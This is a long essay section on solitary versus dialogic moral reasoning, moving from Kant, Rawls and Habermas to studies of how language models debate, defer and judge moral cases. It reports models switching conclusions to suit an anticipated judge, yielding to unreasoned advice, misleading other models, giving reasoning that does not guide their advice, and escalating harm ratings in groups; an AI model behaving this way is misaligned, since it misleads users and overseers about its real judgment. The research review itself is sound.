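A person can apply Kant's test alone, and it catches people who make exceptions for themselves. If Ruth's brother means to move a frail parent out as soon as visiting becomes a nuisance, he probably can't want his own children to adopt the same maxim. But he could also describe the move as finding company for a father who has none, which passes easily. He can't use the test to work out which description is honest, and myside bias will favour the flattering one. In other cases the test seems to permit too much. During the Second World War, a student in occupied Paris asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or join the Free French in England. Everyone in his position could do either, so the test doesn't seem to settle which he should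 choose.

In John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Ruth would begin with judgments she made calmly and is confident of, leaving out any she made while furious with her brother. She would then look for a principle that accounts for them, perhaps that children should never hand a parent over to strangers, and test it on other cases. Suppose she remembers thinking that a neighbour was right to move her own mother into a home after a second bad fall. Ruth must give up either the principle or her opinion of the neighbour, whichever she is less sure of. She might settle on a narrower principle, that nobody should move a parent merely for the children's convenience, and look for cases that conflict with it. In the wider version of the method, she would also consider rival moral theories and the arguments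 for them.

Reflective equilibrium leaves every judgment open to revision, so someone could use it to reject a convention that everyone around her accepts. But she may also give up the wrong judgments. Jefferson reconciled his principles with his slaveholding by adopting false beliefs about Black people. Rawls would have told him to set aside any judgment from which he stood to gain. That is good advice, but a slave owner thinking alone has no one else to make him follow it.

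### Habermas's objection

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that a lone thinker can't find out whether a norm is valid. In his view, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of everyone following it. Under Kant's test, I consider what I could want everybody to do. Habermas thinks I have to discuss the norm with the others, because I will otherwise assume that their interests match mine.

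Suppose Ruth considers the norm that children should look after their frail parents in the parents' own homes. She may be sure she could accept it, both now and when she is eighty. But she can't tell just by thinking whether her brother could accept it, or whether her father would rather have company than keep his house.

One reply is that people can learn what others want without arguing with them. Clarkson's readers learned about slavery from the testimony of people who had seen it. But written testimony covers only what its author thought to mention, and no one will correct a reader who misunderstands it.

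Rawls replied to Habermas in 1995 that his method was not meant only for solitary thinkers, and that in a full reflective equilibrium each citizen has taken account of everyone else's arguments. In defending his method this way, Rawls conceded much of Habermas's point, because a person who begins the procedure alone needs other people's arguments to complete it.

A more damaging reply is that nobody can hold the discussion Habermas describes. A norm about caring for the old affects people who can't take part, such as those with advanced dementia and those not yet born. Someone could speak on their behalf, but would have to imagine what they would say, which is what Habermas criticizes the lone thinker for doing. Each participant in a real discussion also has to judge privately whether the arguments are good. These replies show that real dialogue can't replace solitary judgment, but not that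 Ruth may skip asking the people she could easily ask.

### Agreement as evidence and agreement as part of validity

Some people who insist on dialogue may think that agreement after a good discussion is evidence that a moral view is correct. If three doctors examine you separately and agree that you have measles, you probably do, but their agreement doesn't make you ill. Others who insist on dialogue may think that agreement is part of what makes a norm valid, just as both partners' consent is part of what makes a marriage.

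The argumentative theory supports only the claim about evidence. If only that claim is true, Ruth might reach the right answer alone and have good grounds for it, as some people do with the Wason task. Her friend would be useful to the extent that friends catch mistakes. But if agreement is part of validity, even flawless reasoning on her own would not make her answer valid, because the others would not yet have agreed. She could at most predict correctly that they would.

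Habermas holds a version of the second claim, for moral norms but not for ordinary facts. He means the agreement people would reach if nobody were excluded and only the better argument counted. So he can deny that Virginia's planters made slavery right by agreeing about it, since the people they enslaved had no say. But the closer a discussion comes to this ideal, the less the agreement seems to add, because people would accept a norm for good reasons, and those reasons may make it right whether or not anybody discusses it.

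The claim is most plausible when people have to share a burden. If Ruth and her brother are deciding who visits their father on which days, a fair arrangement may simply be one that both can accept after having their say. The claim is much less plausible for cruelty, since whipping a slave was wrong before anyone discussed it.

### The conduct of ethics professors

If moral reflection makes people better, ethicists, who do the most of it, should behave better than other professors. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews 18 measures of how ethicists behave, including whether they leave litter at conferences and how recently they have spoken to their mothers. On 15 of these, ethicists did not differ significantly from the professors they were compared with. They did worse on library books, since 8.5% of the ethics books that were off the shelf were missing or long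 overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. In the pooled observations, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 20.8% of the time and other philosophers 21.1%.

The other two measures concerned charity, and their results conflict. Two-thirds of ethicists said they had given at least 3% of their income, compared with 42% of other philosophers. But the researchers' offer to donate $10 to charity for a completed survey detectably raised the response rate only among the other philosophers.

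Ethicists differ from other professors more in their opinions than in their conduct. In the same survey, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields. Ethicists were about twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they ate no mammals at all (27% did), which is some evidence for the exception that Kumar and May make for meat. Schwitzgebel and Rust consider this result weak because they tested so many measures.

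Mercier and Sperber, in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, list the ethicists among their examples of how weak solitary moral reasoning is. The findings don't really support this. Ethicists argue with colleagues and students constantly, so their ordinary conduct counts as much against moral discussion as against private reflection. Their conduct is also weak evidence of their judgment, because a person can reach the right conclusion about eating meat and still eat it. Reflection might explain the difference in opinion, but people who already worry about animals may also be more likely to become ethicists.

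### A class on eating meat

The dining-hall experiment that Kumar and May describe measures a change in conduct, which comparisons between professors can't do. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into one group that studied the ethics of eating meat and another that studied charitable giving. The meat group read an article by James Rachels, which argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering that factory farming causes. They could also watch a video with footage from farms. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the group's purchases would not detectably change.

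The researchers obtained dining-card records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other group. Kumar and May mistakenly attribute this result to meal vouchers, which showed no difference between the groups. Only a third of the students redeemed a voucher, and in each group 10% of those who did bought a meatless meal.

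Few students seem to have become vegetarians. Most of the change came from many students buying somewhat less meat. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group, but students' stated opinions were only weakly related to what they bought.

These students had not reflected alone, since each attended a 50-minute discussion. The teaching assistants who led the discussions on meat were all vegetarians, and which assistant a student had may have mattered a good deal. Although all the students had been assigned the same article, 27% of those with the least persuasive assistant agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 59% of those with the most persuasive.

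*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, when some of the assistants ate meat. That study also included group discussion, so measuring the effect of reading and thinking alone would require another group that read the article but never discussed it. Research on charitable giving offers a little evidence. Kumar and May report that people who had only read a philosophical argument pledged slightly more of a possible bonus, though they too were thinking about an argument that someone else had supplied.

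### Inventing an opponent

A person reasoning alone can invent someone to argue with. In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) tested this with 60 undergraduates. Each received a list of a city's problems, such as high rents and teenage crime, and the promises of two candidates for mayor. Half wrote a debate between two television commentators who supported different candidates. The other half wrote an essay on the candidates' merits.

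Of the 30 students who wrote debates, 25 compared the candidates by combining several pieces of evidence, for example by pointing out that building homes and a stadium would both create jobs and lower rents. Only 9 of the 30 essay writers did so. The task partly explains this difference, since it is hard to write a debate about two candidates without comparing them.

The next task is better evidence because it was the same for everyone. Each student wrote a short television speech for the candidate they preferred. Sixty percent of those who had written essays made at least one unsupported claim, such as that a candidate was trustworthy, compared with 20 percent of those who had written debates. The debate writers also mentioned more of the city's problems and criticized the candidates' plans more often.

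Finally, the students read two historians' conflicting accounts of an invented war. Eight of the essay writers, but none of the debate writers, mostly treated historical knowledge as certain fact. Nobody had tested the students beforehand, so some of this difference may have existed already.

Zavala and Kuhn acknowledge that writing a debate may simply have been more fun. They also told the debate writers that both commentators were experts and asked for the best-argued debate they could construct, but asked the essay writers only to consider the candidates' merits. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from being asked to argue well. The study measured how rich the students' arguments were, not whether they chose the better candidate, and the question was not a moral one.

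Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024), in *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, asked people in parks and outside coffee shops what should happen to young people whose parents had brought them to the United States illegally. Some first watched two actors argue about illegal immigration, while others first watched the same actors make nearly the same points in separate speeches. When they explained their own views, 46% of those who had seen the argument discussed both letting the young people stay and sending them back, compared with 29% of those who had seen the speeches. Everyone interviewed favoured letting them stay, so the difference did not arise from people defending different sides.

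Answering questions about their own view, with no opposing view to consider, did not help people. Among those who saw no video, 25% discussed both options if they explained their view straight away, but only 4% did if they first answered questions such as whether the parents should stay too. The groups had only about 30 people each. Still, telling Ruth to "just think about it" may be worse advice than telling her to write down what her brother would say.

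In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which students judged studies of the death penalty. They told some students to be as fair and objective as they could, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side, and this largely removed the bias towards their own views. Like Kant's test, the second instruction makes people apply the same standard even when it doesn't suit them. The first probably failed because the students thought they were already being fair.

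### Asking oneself twice

People can also come to disagree with themselves if they wait and then answer a question again. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later, without warning, asked them to guess again. On average, the mean of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Averaging one person's guess with another person's improved accuracy more.

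Averaging two guesses reduces the typical error only when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the right answer is 100. If someone guesses 80 and later 110, she is wrong by 20 and then by 10, but the average of her guesses, 95, is wrong by only 5. If she guesses 50 and later 70, she is wrong by 50 and then by 30, and the average of her guesses, 60, is wrong by 40, which is also the average of her two errors. One person's guesses tend to fall on the same side because they come from the same knowledge and misconceptions.

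In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested a version of this method in which they told people to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy more than it did for people who had just guessed twice, but less than averaging the first guess with somebody else's.

A person can rarely average two moral verdicts, but both can still contain the same error. If Ruth reconsiders the care home in three weeks, her quarrel with her brother will affect her less. But if she has never thought about how her father spends his weekdays, she will probably overlook it both times.

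### What only a real opponent can bring

Ruth already knew what her friend pointed out, that her father saw nobody from Monday to Friday, and she might well have thought of it herself if she had written out her brother's side of the argument. An imagined opponent seems most useful when, like Ruth, a person has the relevant facts but isn't using them. Zavala and Kuhn's students were in the same position, since both of their commentators drew on the same sheet of information.

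An imagined opponent can't supply facts that the thinker lacks, and it gives up whenever she wants it to. If she writes a weak reply, nobody points this out. Even a live person playing a part may be a poor substitute for one who sincerely disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. A language model that writes both sides of a debate before answering may have similar limits.

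Real opponents have faults too, as Ruth found when her friend began repeating herself. It might be sensible to write the imaginary debate first, then ask someone who disagrees what is missing from it. Ruth's father could tell her whether he is lonely and what he would give up to be less lonely. She can invent his answer, but if his agreement is part of what would make the decision right, an invented answer doesn't count as agreement.

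## Do language models defend and judge arguments as people do?

Suppose Ruth asks a language model whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home. It can write a fluent case for either side, and if she objects, it may agree with her at once. This is a little like the people Mercier and Sperber describe, who argue for one side when speaking but accept good arguments from others. But their explanation can't apply to models, because models did not evolve by persuading one another and a model gains nothing if Ruth's father stays at home.

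Any resemblance would have to come from training, which begins with predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. If people argue one-sidedly, a model that imitates them should produce one-sided arguments too. It is less clear how imitation would affect the way a model judges arguments. People write down their replies to an argument much more often than they record being convinced by it, so imitation might make a model better at rebutting than at conceding.

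Developers then usually adjust the model using human feedback. People compare its answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If they prefer confident answers, the model should learn to argue more confidently, and if they prefer agreement, it should learn to give way to objections, even weak ones. The argumentative theory, by contrast, describes listeners who demand good arguments before they change their minds.

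### Models as debaters

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

| Opponent | Average bet after the opening | After the rebuttal | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
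| A copy of itself, described as equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy of itself, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' bets should add up to about 100. When different models debated each other, the final bets added up to 167 on average, and in 61.7% of these debates both sides bet at least 75. Human college debaters are overconfident too. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, the debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

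The rising bets resemble Ruth's growing certainty as she lies awake composing replies. Each model bet after writing its own speech but before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, so it always had one more speech from its own side than from the other. A sensible debater would allow for the missing speech, and the difference was one speech in every round, so it doesn't easily explain why the bets kept rising.

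A bet on winning also differs from a belief that the motion is right. The experimenters assigned the sides, and a barrister may expect to win a case for a client she thinks is guilty.

The average bet rose much less, from 67 to 70, when Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider both why they might win and why their opponent might. A similar instruction helped the students who judged studies of the death penalty.

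The ten models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen-Max, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's chat model and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. All are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may behave differently. Among these ten, larger models and those trained to reason at length were no less overconfident than the rest.

These debates don't show whether models argue better for views they already favour. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, using o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They put 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion to each model five times and took its most common answer to each as its prior belief, a fairly modest standard for belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which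 left 145.

Before some debates, the experimenters described a judge likely to disagree with a model's usual view and asked the model which side it preferred to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely did so without the description. People who adapt an argument to their audience usually change their reasons and keep their conclusion, because they want the audience to accept it. The models often changed the conclusion itself, as one might expect of a debater with only winning at stake.

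In the debates, each of the four models argued both sides, and all were more persuasive when they argued for their usual view. But when Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments without being told the debater's usual view, it tended to rate the arguments against that view higher. It rated them clearer and more relevant for all four models, and these arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

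This is hard to reconcile with a simple myside bias, which should make arguments for one's own view better. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may resemble lying, which takes people more effort and often produces more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to models.

A simpler explanation may be that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many of the debaters' usual views. It probably did, since developers train these models on similar text. It also chose the same side of a given question 78% to 86% of the time, depending on the format, regardless of who was arguing. If the views were shared, a debater arguing for its own usual view was often arguing for the judge's view as well, and could win with weaker arguments, while debaters on the other side may have needed more evidence. The study had no human judges, who might have decided differently.

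### Models as listeners

When the debaters spoke in turn, Haiku also favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word, so some advantage is reasonable, but a more objective judge would try to allow for it.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a model could change its answer after receiving advice. The experimenters asked a model, usually Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then showed it another model's answer and accuracy, and let it answer again. The adviser was fictitious, so the experimenters could make it agree or disagree. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others that answer was hidden.

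When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time if it was visible. If the first answer was visible and the adviser's was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, although this gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the experimenters said the visible answer came from a different model.

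Trouche and his colleagues found that people were also swayed by whose answer it seemed to be. Participants leaned toward a life-expectancy estimate because they mistook it for their own.

Gemma responded to disagreement much less like people do. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, and compared its changes in confidence with those that Bayes's theorem requires. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma gave opposing advice about 2.6 times the weight the theorem requires, and supporting advice about 1.1 times.

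For example, suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7),

or about 63%, and it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.6 times as far, it would drop to about 36%, and the model would switch.

Gemma switched answers more often when the adviser's accuracy was higher. But an adviser who is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than a coin toss. When such an adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma still switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

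Gemma resembles Mercier and Sperber's stubborn speaker when it can see its earlier response. But it falls short of their vigilant listener, because it gave way too easily to an adviser who offered no reasons. Since the adviser gave no arguments, the experiment can't show whether Gemma would have told good ones from bad.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential, and they propose testing models that have not had this training. Deference can't be the whole explanation, because a merely deferential model should also overweight agreement and should not stick to a visible answer. They also tested Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, o1-preview and a small DeepSeek model. GPT-4o and o1-preview stuck to visible answers as well, while the DeepSeek model didn't follow advice at all.

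A difference in the tasks may explain why models grow more confident against an opponent but yield to an adviser. The debaters had to keep defending an assigned side, while the models with an adviser were free to change their answers.

### Pecher's test of the theory

The argumentative theory predicts a benefit from exchanging arguments and then revising answers, which neither experiment let models do. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, tested the theory in this setting with Mistral Large, Nemotron Nano 3, Qwen3 Coder and the very small Ministral 3. The four models answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Each then criticized the others' answers and revised its own, for four rounds.

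| Condition | What the models did | What happened to their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate | Criticized one another and revised | Rose overall and moved closer together |
| Sham criticism | Received irrelevant information in place of criticism | Hardly changed for the larger models, fluctuated and fell for the smaller ones |
| Solo revision | Revised their own answers with no critics | Stayed almost the same |
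| No revision | Debated, with instructions not to change their answers | Stayed the same, except that Nemotron's rose |

The sham condition suggests that receiving just any message doesn't help, and the solo condition suggests that a second attempt doesn't either. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model that can see its own earlier answer tends to keep it, which may be one reason solo revision failed.

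Pecher also ran the conditions with five copies of GPT-4o-mini that differed only in how randomly they chose their words. One of the more random copies improved almost as much alone as in debate. The randomness had garbled its answers, and Pecher thinks that rereading them helped it express information it already contained.

None of these conditions separates the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of learning the others' answers. Real criticism usually reveals which answer the critic favours, and both the sham and the solo conditions removed that information along with the reasons, so the models might have improved just by learning what the others had answered. The silent groups in Lyon were a test of this in people, and a similar condition would be worth adding here.

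To assess vigilance, Pecher read the arguments on ten randomly chosen questions and counted an argument as correct if it supported the right answer. According to the dissertation's table, the models were right 16 more times in debate than alone, though the figure in the text is 18. Two of the 16 came from the initial answers, before any debate, which leaves 14 out of 160. Mistral Large, the biggest model, did slightly worse in debate than alone. Pecher describes the effect as relatively weak.

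This comparison measures whether debate helps, and only indirectly whether models judge others' arguments better than they produce their own. Pecher's figures on criticism are more relevant. When critics supported the right answer, the model's next answer was right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% when they didn't. But on an easy question, the critics and the model are both likely to be right from the start, so the difference doesn't show that good criticism changed anything. The critics were also instructed to point out errors, so some of the vigilance that the experiment was meant to detect was built into its design.

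Pecher considers the results for identical models the strongest support for the theory. Four copies of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B or Mistral Large gained nothing from debating one another, and the smaller models got slightly worse. Mercier and Sperber would expect this of a group that already agrees. But the truth-wins formula also explains it, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a group of them is less likely to include one with the right answer.

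In a further test, groups of different small models got worse and groups of medium-sized ones improved modestly. A group of large models, consisting of Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-oss 120B and Nova Premier, improved most. Some of its members scored nearly 100%, although others declined, mostly because they put their answers in the wrong format. Claude Opus 4.5 is newer than any debater in the other two studies. The gain suggests that debate can also help strong models, but Pecher ran each test only three times and did no significance tests.

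Majorities sometimes talked a model out of a right answer. On a few occasions, Qwen3 Coder convinced the whole group that Mistral Large was a Qwen3 Coder model. A vigilant listener would have checked the record of the debate, which plainly showed otherwise.

### Dialogue inside a single model

So-called reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, which often read like a conversation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for signs of dialogue in the workings for 8,262 problems, such as a question followed by its answer or a clash between two viewpoints. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's workings were 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question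 and its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's workings included an objection to an earlier assumption about which molecule was involved, while DeepSeek-V3's went straight on to a wrong answer.

To find out whether the dialogue helps, Kim and colleagues altered the activity inside a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They found a pattern of activity that tends to occur with words like "Oh!" when people are talking to each other. When they strengthened this pattern while the model did arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, its success rate rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the pattern, the rate fell to 23.8%. Strengthening other conversational patterns, chosen at random, improved the success rate by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random patterns unrelated to conversation.

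The stronger pattern also made the model check its work and abandon failed attempts more often. Kim and colleagues estimate that these changes account for part of the improvement. The rest may come from the dialogue itself, or from another kind of checking that happens to begin with "Oh!" or "Wait".

Such workings also may not contain several viewpoints at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the number of speakers well in human debates with the names removed, but those debates did have several speakers. A single thinker who writes "but that can't be right" may only be correcting a mistake.

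Kim and colleagues cite Mercier and Sperber to support their own view that reasoning is social, but in one respect their results are awkward for Mercier and Sperber, who had seen no obvious reason to make a solitary machine argue with itself. Kim and colleagues report that when they rewarded small models only for correct answers in the correct format, conversational habits became more common. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues. So arguing with oneself seems useful even to a reasoner with nobody to persuade, as Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran would expect.

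But the models had already learned from human text, which is full of conversation. They may have used dialogue because it was the best way of checking they had picked up, and a reasoner that had never read human writing might check itself differently. The voices in a model's reasoning also share the same knowledge, like the two sides of a debate that a person imagines. This training also depends on rewarding correct answers, and nobody can supply one for Ruth's question about her father.

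## Language models judging moral cases alone and in groups

Even when a moral case has no correct answer, researchers can test whether a model's verdict changes when it reasons first or discusses the case with other models. Verdicts do change, but the cause is harder to identify, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time even if nobody has argued with it.

### Reasoning before giving advice

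In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) used requests for advice to test whether models stick more closely to their own values when they reason before answering. For each request, a model first indicated which of ten broad values, such as security, tradition and achievement, the advice should encourage or discourage. It then gave advice twice, once straight away and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. A separate judge, also built from language models, decided which values the advice promoted.

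The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values. A perfect match would score 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Advice given at once | Advice given after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that sounds principled but doesn't guide what the model then does. GPT-4o's reasoning often included values like achievement and power that its advice left out. If someone asked about a promotion in a distant city, for example, the reasoning might describe the job as a great achievement, while the advice covered only the risks of moving.

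The drops are small, and a poorer match doesn't always mean worse advice. The models stated their values before thinking the case through, so reasoning may sometimes have improved on their first opinion. The scoring also treats the model as neutral about any value its advice doesn't mention, so a reply that covers fewer points can score lower even if it recommends the same thing.

These results don't show myside bias, because the models had not yet given any advice to defend, though they may seem to support Mercier and Sperber, who expect little from solitary reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four models, did slightly better after reasoning.

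### Groups of identical models

Keshmirian and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Working alone, each model rated how acceptable a harmful act was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and were told to work toward a consensus. Each copy then gave a final rating that it was told to treat as private.

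The groups accepted more harm than the lone models did. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.4 times as high (a difference of 0.31 in log-odds). Keshmirian's human groups in Munich showed almost the same ratio, though with a different mix of cases. In personal dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, such as by pushing him, the odds were 1.8 times as high (0.59 in log-odds). If a lone model rated such an act at least 4 in 30% of cases, a model in a group would do so in about 44%. Groups and lone models did not differ significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those that involve flipping a switch.

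The members of each group were copies of one model, so the groups lacked the real disagreement that the argumentative theory requires. The theory predicts that like-minded groups will polarize. On personal dilemmas, the lone models' average ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all on the disapproving side of 4, so polarization should have made the groups less accepting. Instead, the average rose, though polarization may have occurred on some individual dilemmas.

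The only discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues print suggests another explanation. In the case discussed, an enemy doctor who performs fatal experiments in wartime tells a parent to hand over one of two children, or he will take both. The first copy rates choosing a child at 2. The second agrees with the first's analysis, emphasizes the coercion and rates it 3. The first then moves to 4 and the second to 5. Both end the discussion at 6, and one gives a rating of 7 in private.

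After the first few turns, the copies mostly praise and repeat each other's points. The main new idea is that choosing shows "moral resilience". They also suggest several times that the rating may need to be higher because it underestimates how complex the situation is, but complexity is no reason to think the choice more acceptable. A rating of 6 may still be sensible, since the doctor would otherwise kill both children. But neither copy argues for a lower rating, and they seem to reach 6 largely by each going a little further than the other.

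The comparison between lone models and groups is also flawed because a lone model answered once, whereas a copy in a group gave seven ratings and was told to adjust its opinion if the arguments warranted it. A fairer comparison would have had the lone model reconsider its answer six times.

Small changes in wording can affect how models answer moral questions. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o's apparent reluctance to divert the trolley in an earlier study came from safety refusals triggered by the wording "Should I...?" When asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, all four models in Himmelreich's study gave mostly utilitarian answers.

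The copy still had the whole discussion in its context when it gave its final rating, including its own earlier ratings, so the final rating also wasn't private in the way a person's is. Gemma tends to stick to an answer that is in its context.

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some models accepted more harm because they became more impartial. They measured this with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which scores equal concern for everyone separately from willingness to harm some people for the sake of others. They report that, with all six models pooled, equal concern rose significantly in groups. But in their table, equal concern fell in five of the six models, significantly in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ, and barely rose in Qwen3. Willingness to harm rose significantly in every model except Qwen3.

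Some signs in the table may be reversed, because elsewhere the paper describes a negative coefficient for QwQ and a positive one for GPT-4.1 as increases in the same thing. As printed, the figures suggest that most of the groups became more willing to harm people without becoming more impartial.

In the scenarios from the CNI model, with all the language models pooled, ratings rose significantly in only one of the four types of case, where both the norm and the consequences favour acting. Giving more weight to consequences, giving more weight to norms, or being readier to act could each explain that rise, so the result doesn't identify the cause. Groups also didn't always accept more harm. On a separate set of dilemmas about harmful omissions, such as not telling a friend that her partner is unfaithful, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 were less accepting in groups than alone.

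### Different models, answering together or in turn

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen set up debates using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, models that actually disagreed. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those that had divided the forum's users most. The models could blame the post's author, the other party, both or neither, or say that they needed more information. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. Sachdeva and van Nuenen instructed the models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch just to reach consensus.

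In one format, two models answered simultaneously, read each other's verdicts and explanations, and answered again if they disagreed. They agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the posts. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. These percentages include the debates that ended in immediate agreement. In the 464 debates where GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six and Gemini in 412.

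When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 no longer appeared resistant to influence. It immediately agreed with Claude in nearly 90% of the debates where Claude went first, while Claude immediately agreed with GPT-4.1 in only about 40% of those where GPT-4.1 went first. The two models agreed on 66% of the posts when neither could see the other's answer, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree.

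Sachdeva and van Nuenen account for these patterns with a statistical model of inertia and conformity. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat the verdict it gave in the previous round. Conformity is its tendency to adopt verdicts that others have given, estimated separately for earlier rounds and the current one. The odds of a verdict are proportional to

*b* × *I*ˢ × *P*ᵐ × *W*ᵏ.

Here *b* reflects the model's general preferences and the particular dilemma. The exponent *s* is 1 if the model gave this verdict in the last round and 0 if it didn't. The exponent *m* is the number of times others gave the verdict in earlier rounds, and *k* is the number of times they have given it in the current round. The table gives the estimates.

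| Factor | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I*, the model's own last verdict | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| *P*, another's verdict in an earlier round | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| *W*, another's verdict in the current round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 is choosing whether to blame the author or the other party, and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either. In a simultaneous debate, it gives its first verdict before seeing the other model's. In round two, its own verdict has a weight of 8.31 and the other model's has a weight of 1.30, so it switches about 14% of the time. If the models take turns and GPT-4.1 speaks second, it has no earlier verdict of its own in round one. The other model's verdict then has a weight of 9.20, against 1 for the alternative, so GPT-4.1 agrees about 90% of the time.

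GPT-4.1 could be the least likely of the three models to change its verdict in one format and the most likely to conform in the other, even if its tendencies stayed the same, because the formats differed in whether it gave its own verdict before or after seeing the other model's.

The statistical model accounts for verdicts but not the quality of the arguments, so some of the apparent conformity may be reasonable persuasion. But GPT-4.1 could read the other model's explanation in both formats. If the explanation had been the main influence, it should have been nearly as persuasive one round later, whereas the estimated weight falls from 9.20 to 1.30. This suggests that timing mattered more than reasons, though not conclusively, because by the later round GPT-4.1 had also written its own argument to weigh against the other model's.

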